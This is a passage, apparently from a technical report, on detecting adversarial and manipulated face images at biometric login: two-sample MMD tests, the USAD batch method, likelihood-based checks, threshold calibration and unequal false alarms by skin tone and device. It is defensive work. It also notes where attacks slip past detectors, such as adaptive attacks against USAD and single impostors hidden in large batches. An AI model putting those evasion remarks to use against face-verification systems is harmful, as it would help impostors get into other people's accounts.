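Suppose z₁ describes neighbor differences, z₂ describes high-frequency energy, and their correlation is 0.8 because a noisy camera raises both. If both z-scores are 2, D² is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. If one is 2 and the other is −2, D² is 14.4/0.36, or 40. Each statistic alone is equally unusual in both cases, but the second combination almost never occurs in genuine captures. The check then ranks the image's D² among those of reference images, preferably ones it didn't use to calculate the averages and the correlation.

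### Comparing two sets of images

A two-sample test starts with a reference set and a batch of new images, and tests whether both come from the same distribution. The test that researchers have used most for adversarial examples measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets that depends on how similar their members are. It needs a function that scores the similarity of two images, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

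k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / w²)

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that describe the two images, such as their pixels, their pixel statistics or features from a neural network. The kernel equals 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *w* sets how quickly it falls. With reference images *x* and batch images *y*, the distance is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

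The first average is over all pairs of different reference images, the second over all pairs within the batch, and the third over all pairs with one image from each set. If the sets have the same distribution, images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set, and the terms cancel.

In a small example, one number represents each image, the standard deviation of its neighbor differences, and *w* is 1. Three reference images have values of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and a batch of two has values of 3.4 and 3.6. The average similarity is 0.92 within the reference set, 0.96 within the batch and 0.20 between the two. MMD² is therefore 0.92 + 0.96 − 2 × 0.20, or about 1.5.

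Whether 1.5 is a large value depends on how much MMD² varies by chance for sets of this size. A permutation test estimates this from the images themselves:

1. Calculate MMD² for the real reference set and batch.
2. Put all the images into one pool.
3. Shuffle the pool and split it into two new sets of the original sizes.
4. Calculate MMD² for the new sets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example R = 100.
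6. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (R + 1).

If the batch is genuine, shuffling makes no systematic difference, so the real value should be typical of the list. The test flags the batch if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05. With a level of 0.05, the chance of flagging a genuine batch is at most 5%, however many shuffles the test uses.

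The five images in the example allow only ten splits, and the real split has the largest MMD², so its p-value is 1/10. Although the two sets look completely different, they contain too few images for a smaller p-value.

When the batch is a single image, each split puts a different image in the batch, and the p-value is again a rank among N + 1 images. In this sense, PixelDefend's detector is a permutation test with a batch of one. It is usable on one image because the likelihood separates attacks from genuine images better than raw pixel distances do.

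The false alarm guarantee also depends on the batch and reference images being interchangeable. Ten frames of one person in one room resemble each other far more than ten images from a varied reference set, so the test would probably flag them even if they were unaltered. A batch should contain separate logins, with roughly the same mix of people, cameras and lighting as the reference set.

### How large a batch has to be

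In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied an MMD test to handwritten digits (MNIST), Android apps and medical data. They compared the raw input values and repeated each test on 200 random batches of a given size. The table shows the smallest batch size at which the test detected the attack in all 200 repetitions, at a significance level of 0.05. JSMA changes only the few input values with the most influence. The last two columns are attacks on simpler kinds of classifier.

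| Data | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Medical data | 50 | 10 | No result | 50 |

In most cases 50 inputs were enough. But every input in these batches was an attack, and some of the changes were very large. The FGSM budget for digits was 0.275, which is about 70 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Attacks on faces typically use 8 levels. The decision tree attack on digits changed only one pixel on average, and the altered images had an MMD of 0.10 from the training images, about the same as unaltered digits.

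Grosse and colleagues state that such a test can't judge individual inputs, because one example reveals too little about the distribution it came from. They tried the MMD test with a single input, and some simple outlier tests, and found that many of these methods couldn't handle data with so many values. To identify individual attacks, they instead trained the classifier with an extra output class for adversarial examples, which requires examples of attacks.

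They also tried sorting inputs by class and testing each class separately, which reduced the necessary batch size in some cases. A login service could similarly compare images only with references from the same camera model. Those references should vary less, so smaller changes would stand out.

### Why the test failed on stronger attacks

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The test failed to detect the attack at the 0.05 level with 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images. They had designed the attack only to fool the classifier with as small a change as possible, not to avoid detection.

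The size of the changes explains much of this. In another of their experiments, CIFAR-10 images changed by 0.169 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes on a scale one unit wide. Spread over 3,072 values, that is typically about 0.8 levels per value. For digits the typical change was about 19 levels, still much less than the 70 in the earlier FGSM test.

Raw pixels are also a poor input for the kernel. Two grayscale crops of unrelated faces, each 112 by 112 pixels with a brightness standard deviation of 50 levels, have a squared distance of about 12,544 × (50² + 50²), or 63 million. Changing every pixel in one of them by +8 or −8 at random adds 12,544 × 8², or 0.8 million, an increase of only 1.3%.

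Most of this small effect cancels out in MMD². Suppose *w*² is also 63 million. The average similarity is 0.3679 within the reference set, 0.3632 between the sets and 0.3586 within the attacked batch. The between-set average is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so MMD² is only about 0.00006. With 100 images in each set, chance variation would usually be much larger than that. But the same attack raises the standard deviation of neighbor differences from 2 to 11.5, so an MMD test on that statistic would need very few images.

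Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. They also criticized detectors that work on raw pixel values as too simple. This criticism is a good reason not to expect useful results from running a general-purpose test on whole images, but it doesn't rule out pixel statistics designed to bring out small changes.

### Features from the classifier

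Later researchers mostly applied the test to a neural network's features instead of pixels. An attack changes pixels as little as possible but has to change the network's output a great deal, so its effect is easier to see in the features. There are also far fewer features than pixels, so estimating their distribution takes fewer images.

Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, compared the class probabilities that a network gave to new images with those for about 100 reference images of the same class. They used MMD and the closely related energy distance:

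D² = 2 · average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖

The energy distance has the same structure as MMD but uses ordinary distances instead of similarities. The table gives its AUC on CIFAR-10, averaged over classes and, for the first two attacks, over budgets from about 3 to 77 levels.

| Images in the batch | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.884 | 0.942 |
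| 5 | 0.831 | 0.919 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.948 |
| 20 | 0.874 | 0.929 | 0.954 |

The method worked fairly well even on single images, and larger batches helped most against FGSM. Carlini-Wagner was the easiest attack to detect, although it was the attack that had defeated the pixel-based test. This is probably because it can stop as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the class probabilities close to evenly divided. An attacker could continue until the network was confident, but that would change the image more. The network was also weak, with an accuracy of only 71.8% on unaltered images.

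Kernel density estimation tests a single image by averaging the kernel similarity between its features and those of training images in the predicted class. A low value means that the image is unusual for that class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested this method on CIFAR-10 and found that 80% of attacked images received a higher value than the originals. The attack had moved their features to a region where genuine images of the wrong class were common.

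This is a particular concern for face verification, because someone trying to pass as another person moves the embedding of their image toward that person's enrolled embedding, which comes from a genuine face. The image's embedding may then look ordinary, even if features from earlier in the network do not.

### Small batches with USAD

The most recent method here is from June 2026. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues first measured how quickly MMD's power, the share of attacked batches it detects, falls as batches shrink. With features from the classifier, its power was 91% for batches of 100 images, 78% for 50 and 59% for 20.

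They say this is because MMD responds mainly to shifts in the average position of the features. Adversarial examples may instead be more spread out, or more sensitive to small disturbances, with little change in the average. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), measures both properties.

The first statistic is the variance discrepancy (VD). With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the statistic is

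VD = (V of the reference set − V of the batch)²

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the reference set and 0.45 in the batch, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and VD is 0.15², or 0.0225.

The second statistic measures how stable an image's features are under noise. USAD adds faint random noise, with a standard deviation of one level, to each image 200 times. It then computes a covariance matrix for each image, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. The test computes MMD between the matrices of the reference set and those of the batch. USAD then combines the two statistics with a formula like the Mahalanobis distance and runs a permutation test on the result.

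The next table gives the power of three methods on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attack with a budget of 4 levels. Every image in the batches was an attack, and the false alarm rate was 5%. SAMMD is a 2021 method that applies MMD to the classifier's features, and MMD-DUAL combines several kernels.

| Images in the batch | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | 49% | 98% | 100% |
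| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

MMD-DUAL is also an MMD test but needs far fewer images than SAMMD, so better kernels help. VD on its own also reached 100% with 10 images. It takes about 0.02 seconds per test on these small images, compared with 0.13 seconds for USAD.

USAD is less reliable against smaller changes to larger photographs. On ImageNet, with batches of 50, it detected 99% of PGD batches at a budget of 4 levels, 81% at 2 levels and only 22% at 1 level. USAD also loses power if the attacker takes its statistic into account when computing the perturbation. Against a PGD attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, its power fell to 82% with 10 images but recovered almost completely with 20. The power of VD alone fell to 19% with 10 images, so the slower stability test is worth including. USAD detected only 45% of 50-image batches from a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to it.

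Zhou and colleagues tested general photographs and a small set of videos, but no face images, so their results may not carry over to face matchers used for login. USAD also uses the classifier's internal features, which a closed commercial matcher may not expose. An operator could instead apply VD or MMD to a list of pixel statistics, but would have to measure that version's statistical power separately.

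### What a login service can do with a batch test

Zhou and colleagues describe USAD as a monitor for incoming traffic, used alongside detectors for individual images. When a batch looks suspicious, a service can slow down requests from its source, run more expensive checks, or ask a person to investigate. It shouldn't refuse everyone in the batch, because if 5 of 50 images are attacks, that would turn away 45 legitimate users. A batch test also has to wait for enough logins to arrive, and by then the first attacker may already have access.

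Most of the results above come from batches that contained only attacks. Zhou and colleagues also mixed attacked and genuine images from CIFAR-10, using a PGD budget of 8 levels and 100 reference images. The table gives the share of batches that USAD flagged at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Attacks in the batch | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
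| 10% | 65% | 84% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | No attacks included | 9% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

With one attack among 50 images, USAD flagged 5% of batches, the same as its false alarm rate. Larger batches with the same share of attacks helped little, partly because the reference set stayed the same size. For a reference set of *n* images and a batch of *m*, the test's effective sample size is *nm*/(*n* + *m*). With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it cannot exceed 100. Detecting half the share of attacks with the same power requires about four times the effective sample size, so the reference set has to grow along with the batch.

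A single impostor at an office door will therefore almost certainly go unnoticed in a batch of ordinary logins. Batch tests are more suitable for attacks that involve many images. In the query attacks by Kim and colleagues, for example, a matching service received 100 generated faces for each target. These would make up 1% of a batch that also contained 9,900 genuine images from other customers, but they may make up the entire batch if the service groups images by customer account, and the test is then most likely to detect them. Grouping by device or network address could similarly expose someone who tries prepared images on many accounts. Images from one account or device will also usually share a camera and lighting, so the reference images should match these as closely as possible.

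A single video login can supply dozens of frames, which could be tested as a batch. In a test on 65 action videos, Zhou and colleagues compared 40-frame clips from attacked videos with clean clips of the same kind of action, and USAD detected 81.5% of the attacks with no false alarms. However, they had clean versions of the attacked videos. A login service has no clean recording of the same moment, and comparing the frames with other people's videos would also pick up differences in face, room and camera.

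Once a batch test flags a group, the service still has to find which images caused it. USAD can rank images by how much each contributes to the result, so an investigator knows which to check first. The false alarm guarantee applies only to the batch, so a high rank is not enough reason to refuse a particular person.

An alarm may also have a harmless cause, because the test detects any difference from the reference set that affects its statistics. When Zhou and colleagues tested unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, VD flagged 9.75% of batches and the stability statistic flagged 7.77%, rather than the intended 5%. With stricter thresholds that flagged only 1% of these harmless batches, both statistics still detected more than 99% of PGD batches with a budget of 4 levels. A login service could set its threshold the same way, using genuine captures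 from a later month or a new phone model. It should also expect alarms after a camera update that changes noise reduction or color, and collect new reference images then.

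## Setting the rejection threshold and counting false alarms

The rejection threshold sets how unusual an image must be before the check rejects it. Suppose a service handles a million logins a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its check catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine logins.

| | Logins | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Genuine users | 999,900 | 9,999 |

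Attacks make up only 0.9% of the refusals, so a reviewer would see about 111 genuine users for every attack. If attacks rose to 10,000 in a million logins, the same check would refuse 9,000 attacks and 9,900 genuine users, so almost half of the refusals would be correct.

For half of the refusals on an ordinary day to be attacks, the check could refuse no more than 90 genuine users, a false alarm rate of 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. A rank test can't produce a p-value that low without more than 11,000 reference images. With barely that many, the test refuses an image only if the image is more extreme than every reference, so one odd reference, such as a capture with a thumb over the lens, could let many attacks through. With 111,000 references, the threshold depends on the tenth most extreme one, which is much more stable.

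Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more attacks through. Suppose that the standard deviation of the differences between neighboring pixels follows a bell curve across images, with a mean of 2.0 levels for genuine captures and 3.5 for attacked ones, and a standard deviation of 0.4 levels for both. With a threshold of 2.93 levels, the false alarm rate is 1% and the check detects 92% of attacks. With a threshold of 3.5, the false alarm rate falls to 0.009%, but the check detects only 50% of attacks.

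A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false alarm rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. They found that one type of detector had to flag 40% of genuine images to catch 70% of attacks on small color photographs. In the example above, that would mean refusing 400,000 genuine users to stop 70 attacks.

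False alarms also accumulate when a check applies several tests and refuses an image that fails any of them. Ten independent tests with a false alarm rate of 1% each would together refuse 9.6% of genuine images. Carlini and Wagner measured this effect in a detector made of a series of classifiers, where the first classifier wrongly flagged 37% of genuine handwritten digits and the whole series flagged 92%. Combining the statistics into one distance and ranking that distance once avoids the problem.

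### Unusual images that nobody attacked

Harmless changes can make images as unusual as attacks do. Grosse and colleagues changed handwritten digits in several ways and measured the MMD between the changed digits and the training data. The table gives averages over sets of 1,000 images.

| Change to the digits | Attack? | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.105 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels changed | Yes | 0.140 |
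| FGSM, budget of about 18 levels | Yes | 0.281 |
| Mirroring | No | 0.306 |
| FGSM, budget of about 70 levels | Yes | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | No | 1.021 |
| Subsampling | No | 2.159 |

Any threshold low enough to flag the milder FGSM attack would also flag all three harmless changes. Blur moved the digits further from the training data than even the strong attack. (According to the paper's text, blur significantly raises only the energy distance, but in its table the MMD rises almost tenfold and the energy distance falls slightly.) Mirroring probably matters less for faces, which are nearly symmetrical, but a greasy lens or poor focus can blur any login image.

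A detector can also appear to work because of an accident in the test data. Carlini and Wagner found that this was why Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal-component method worked only on handwritten digits. The digits are centered in a square grid, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consisted mostly of these pixels and together held less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks made the border pixels slightly positive, which was easy to detect because the change was enormous relative to that variance.

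Color photographs have no such border, so this signal disappears. Even on digits, an attacker might avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

Face data can contain similar accidents. For example, alignment software may fill a corner of the crop with black when a face is near the edge of the frame. A team might also make its attack images from downloaded JPEG files but take its genuine images directly from a camera, and the detector may then be recognizing only JPEG compression. A simple control is to put unaltered photographs through every step used to make the attack images except the attack itself. If the detector rejects these photographs too, the processing explains at least part of its apparent success.

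### Why a model can prefer foreign images

Generative models such as the one in PixelDefend often fail to assign low likelihoods to images unlike their training data, so they are not a reliable way to avoid choosing statistics by hand.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this difference makes a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as likely as a typical image of the kind the model was trained on.

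Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, had the same problem with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

Images that are easy to predict get higher likelihoods. House-number images have about the same average colors as CIFAR-10 images, but the variance of their pixel values is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the color channel. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of either collection by moving its pixels toward gray, and images of a single color had the highest likelihood.

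A very simple model shows the same effect. Suppose it treats each pixel value as an independent draw from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 50. The logarithm of the likelihood then contains the term

−(x − 128)² / (2 × 50²)

for each value *x*. This averages −0.50 for training images and −0.32 for a flatter image with a standard deviation of 40. Over the 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 color crop, the flatter image comes out about 10²⁹⁰⁰ times as likely, although the model would almost never generate one like it.

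Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula published in 2022. If P is the distribution of genuine images, Q that of foreign images and M the model, the average log-likelihood of genuine images exceeds that of foreign images by

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a set of images, and H, the entropy, measures how varied the images are. Suppose KL is 100 bits for genuine images and 2,000 for foreign ones, but the foreign images have 3,000 bits less entropy. KL + H for the foreign images minus KL + H for the genuine ones is then 2,000 − 100 − 3,000 = −1,100 bits, so the foreign images have the higher likelihood even though the model fits them much worse.

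Random noise increases entropy, so adding it should reverse the order. Glow had given the house numbers the higher likelihoods, but it rejected nearly all of them after Kim and Yoon added noise with a standard deviation of only about 2.5 levels, which hardly changed the content of the pictures. The same effect explains why PixelDefend's detector may miss smooth false faces.

### Attempts to correct the likelihood

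One remedy is to check for unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, applied this idea to batches. Their statistic is the absolute difference between a batch's average log-likelihood and the training set's. They set the threshold by drawing many random batches from genuine images held out of training and choosing the value that the statistic stayed below for 99% of them.

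With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and 100% of ten-image batches, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. But it failed to detect CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles when Glow was trained on celebrity faces. The CIFAR-10 images and the faces had almost the same distribution of likelihoods, and the CIFAR-10 average was closer to the training average than the average for new faces, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR-10 images without also rejecting the faces.

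Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed comparing two models instead. The first is an ordinary model of the training data. The second learns from copies in which random values replace some of the originals, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the meaningful structure but preserves general background statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

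where *p* is the ordinary model and *p₀* the background model. If both models predict a plain background equally well, its contribution cancels, and the score depends mainly on the rest of the image.

Kim and Yoon tested these remedies with another model trained on CelebA faces. The table gives the AUC for separating foreign images from faces. A value below 0.5 means the faces usually score as more suspicious than the foreign images.

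| Score | House numbers | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Typicality | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Similarity to reference images | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score in the last row comes from comparing an image's features with those of genuine images, without using likelihood. The features come from a network trained on a large general collection of photographs. Kim and Yoon's method uses this similarity to decide how much noise to add before measuring the likelihood. Their method scored 1.00 in both tests, but so did the similarity alone. These tests are easy for a login system, because its face detector should already reject a truck or a house number. They don't show that the same features would separate a genuine face from a manipulated one.

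A generative model that fits its data better won't necessarily be a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a model of image features equivalent to the one behind a common Mahalanobis-distance detector. Detection improved steadily as the researchers made the model fit its own data worse. A check that uses a Mahalanobis distance to combine pixel statistics should therefore be compared, on real attacks, with simpler ways of combining them.

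Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood can mislead even when the model is perfect, because its value depends on how the data are represented. Suppose brightness *x* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If software stores *y* = x², the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for a dark pixel with x = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with x = 0.9. The dark pixel now looks nine times as likely as the bright one, although the scene is the same. Cameras also apply brightness curves, so changing the curve could change which faces a likelihood check flags.

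### Innocent changes in face captures

Zhou and colleagues warn that their batch test needs reference images that represent the conditions in which the system is used. A check on single images needs them too, and those conditions change often. The table lists the likely effects of these changes, based on how cameras and image processing work, but the size of the effects has to be measured on each system.

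| Innocent change | Likely effect on the pixels | What it can resemble |
|---|---|---|
| New phone model or camera update | Different noise, color and sharpening | A recording from another camera |
| Phone beautification | Less fine detail in the skin | A generated face or digital morph |
| Stronger compression | Less fine detail, visible edges between blocks | An injected file |
| Dim light | More noise, or less detail if the phone removes the noise | A computed perturbation or a generated face |
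| Skin tone that is rare in the references | Different brightness, color and noise | Colored light or a computed perturbation |

Dim light shows how large these effects can be. A pixel that records *n* photons varies randomly by about √n. With 10,000 photons, the variation is 100, or 1% of the signal. With a quarter of the light, the variation is 50 out of 2,500, or 2%. If the camera then brightens the picture to the same level, the noise is twice as strong. On smooth skin, the differences between neighboring pixels in the earlier example would rise from 2.0 to about 4.0 levels, which is more than the 3.5 caused by the attack.

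Beautification can lower the same statistic. If smoothing reduces the differences to 0.8 levels, the image is three standard deviations below the genuine average, and a check that tests both ends of the ranking may reject it. Testing only the upper end would accept these users, but it would also accept more of the smooth generated faces.

### Unequal false alarms

These changes affect some users more than others. Darker skin reflects less light, so at the same exposure the image is noisier once the camera brightens it. A cheaper phone may have a smaller sensor that collects less light. If most reference images come from people with light skin and expensive phones, other people's ordinary captures will more often be outliers.

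An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose that neighbor differences average 2.0 levels for 90% of users and 2.4 for the other 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 levels in both groups. A threshold of 3.03 refuses 1% of genuine images overall, but it refuses a much larger share of them in the smaller group than in the larger one.

| Group | Genuine logins a day | False alarm rate | Refused |
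|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900,000 | 0.5% | About 4,400 |
| Minority | 100,000 | 5.6% | About 5,600 |

The minority accounts for a tenth of the logins but more than half of the false alarms. People in this group are also likely to be refused repeatedly, because their skin and phone don't change between attempts.

NIST's figures show how matcher errors vary between demographic groups, not how the image check's errors do. The check uses different information, so it could refuse many images from a group that the matcher handles well.

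Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group would equalize the false alarm rates, but the system would have to classify people by race or skin tone. Raising the minority's threshold to 3.33 would also let an attacker who imitates that group submit images with larger deviations without being rejected. Correcting for the conditions that cause the difference is usually better. For example, the software can compare an image's noise with the noise in reference images that have similar facial brightness and camera sensitivity. If a large gap remains, the operator should replace the statistic or give it less weight.

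### A procedure for setting the threshold

The following steps apply to a single statistic or to several combined into one distance.

1. **Collect references for each type of device.** Include captures from ordinary use, with poor light, old phones and compressed video. A bank that supports 500 phone models and wants 11,000 references for each would need 5.5 million images, so it may have to group phones with similar cameras or accept a higher false alarm rate for rare models. An attacker who injects images may also be able to lie about the device, so the software should verify the phone model where it can.

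2. **Separate the data by person.** One group of people supplies the images for calculating averages and correlations, another supplies the ranking references, and a third supplies the test images. Splitting by image would put the same person in several groups and make the false alarm rate look too low. Many captures of one person also add less information than their number suggests. If *m* captures of each person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* images are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 200 people, 50 captures each and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 images are worth only about 390.

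3. **Choose the false alarm rate from what the service can handle.** If staff can help 1,000 wrongly refused users a day out of a million logins, the rate can be at most 0.1%. With 19,999 references, the check should then refuse an image only if at most 19 references are at least as extreme, which gives a p-value of 20/20,000. It is safer to use ranks than a bell-curve formula here, because genuine captures often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

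4. **Measure errors on the third set of people.** Report false alarms by skin tone, age, sex, device and lighting, and by combinations of these where there are enough images. Small groups give very uncertain results. If a check refuses none of *n* independent genuine images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% in one group therefore takes about 3,000 independent images with no refusals. If 5 of 2,000 images are refused, the estimate is 0.25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.6%.

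5. **Run the check without refusing anyone.** For a few weeks, the software can record what it would have done while other safeguards decide the logins. This often reveals cameras and conditions that are missing from the references.

6. **Monitor the refusal rate and recalibrate when conditions change.** At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million genuine logins should produce about 10,000 refusals, with a random variation of about 100. A rise to 12,000 is far too large to be chance, and 100 attacks a day couldn't cause it. The operator should look for a camera or app update, while also considering a large attack. Separate counts for each device make the cause easier to find.

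Recalibration can introduce errors if the new references come only from accepted logins. Suppose the check refuses the most extreme 1% of genuine images, and each month the operator resets the threshold to refuse the most extreme 1% of the images the check accepted. Each new reference set lacks the most unusual genuine images, so the threshold gets stricter every month. After 12 resets, the check would refuse about 12% of genuine images (1 − 0.99¹³).

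New references should therefore include refused images from users whose identity the service has confirmed in another way. The service should also limit how many images each account can contribute, so that an attacker can't submit many slightly unusual images and gradually make the check accept them as normal.

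## How well detectors work on face images

Detectors for manipulated faces usually score well on attacks similar to the ones they learned from, and much worse on new kinds. Most published results come from trained detectors, which are neural networks or other classifiers that learn from examples. Only a few come from plain pixel statistics.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Studies of attack detection often use three error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack images that the detector accepts as genuine, so it equals one minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine images that the detector refuses, which is the false alarm rate. The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of the two:

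ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

A detector that accepts everything has an APCER of 100%, a BPCER of 0% and an ACER of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

One entry in the competition described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) did this. The organizers gave teams genuine faces and faces altered by ten attacks, then tested the teams' detectors on private images altered by four attacks, three of which were not in the training data. They did not report ACER, but it can be calculated from the other two rates.

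| Entry | APCER | BPCER | ACER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 1.8% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 8.6% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 4.6% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 7.9% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.4661 |

A login service might prefer Team-Roma's detector to BioLab-0, the small neural network that won the competition and has the lowest ACER. With a million genuine logins and 100 attacks a day, BioLab-0 would refuse about 34,700 genuine users and miss fewer than one attack, while Team-Roma's detector would refuse 4,300 and miss about nine. ACER gives both error rates equal weight, even though genuine users far outnumber attackers.

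BioLab-0's high AUC means that a different threshold would have greatly reduced its false alarms. The teams trained their detectors on celebrity and web photographs, but the test images resembled visa photographs, so thresholds that suited the training images probably didn't suit the test images.

The best detectors had AUCs close to 1 on computed perturbations, including the kind they had not seen. The hardest attack was a much cruder one that draws a grid of black lines over the face, on which Team-Roma's AUC was only 0.773. A plain pixel statistic might do better. If ten vertical lines, each one pixel wide, cross a skin area 112 pixels wide with a brightness of 150, 20 of the 111 neighbor differences in each row rise to about 150. This raises their typical size from 2 levels to about 64. But the competition used grids only for dodging, so this weakness matters less for a login.

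### Plain pixel statistics on faces

The main face-specific evidence on pixel statistics comes from two older detectors that later researchers retested. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a detector for universal perturbations, fixed patterns that mislead a matcher when added to almost any image. The detector applies principal component analysis to the pixel values and classifies the result with a support vector machine. The other detector uses the steganalysis features that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested on photographs of objects.

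Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, trained both detectors, and an ordinary neural network for comparison, on genuine faces and faces altered by six dodging attacks. For each attack, they tested the detectors on 9,164 genuine photographs from LFW and the same number of attacked ones. The table gives the accuracy on each balanced set, where guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | Principal components | Steganalysis | Neural network |
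|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.3% | 88.8% | 98.9% |
| PGD | 74.3% | 89.3% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 56.8% | 76.0% | 95.9% |
| AdvFaces (changes mainly the eyes, nose and mouth) | 51.1% | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| GFLM (warps the face) | 65.3% | 59.0% | 99.9% |
| SemanticAdv (edits features such as hair or makeup) | 76.8% | 78.6% | 99.9% |
| Average | 64.3% | 74.3% | 97.5% |

Steganalysis had an average ACER of about 26% and principal components about 36%, even though both statistical detectors were trained on all six attacks. Results were similar on two other face collections, where steganalysis averaged 71% to 73% accuracy and principal components 63% to 69%. A third hand-designed detector, based on image entropy, averaged only 57% accuracy on LFW.

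The differences between attacks are what one would expect from how they affect pixel statistics. FGSM and PGD change pixels all over the face, which disturbs the relationships between neighboring pixels that steganalysis measures. Warping mostly moves existing pixels without adding noise, and AdvFaces leaves most of the image alone. The principal-component detector was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for a fixed pattern repeated in every attacked image, while these attacks calculated a new change for each face.

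These figures may understate what pixel statistics can do. Steganalysis detected one-step attacks on photographs of objects with at least 94.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% here, possibly because the detectors here worked on faces that software had already aligned and resized to 160 by 160 pixels, which removes some of the traces. Deb and colleagues also used a decision threshold of 0.5 for every detector, so a detector whose scores separated the images well at a different threshold would look worse than it was.

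The neural network lost most of its advantage on attacks it had not been trained on. When Deb and colleagues trained it only on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, its accuracy was 68.6% on AdvFaces, 50.0% on GFLM and 50.2% on SemanticAdv. The principal-component detector scored 60.8%, 50.1% and 50.3%. Deb and colleagues did not report this test for steganalysis.

Both statistical detectors learned from attacked images, so they are not strictly pixel-distribution checks. A check that uses only genuine images can't become too dependent on particular attacks, but it has less information about what to look for, so its accuracy on familiar attacks could be lower than in the table. The face studies in the rest of this section all tested trained detectors, so they provide only indirect evidence about such a check.

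### Detectors that read the matcher's features

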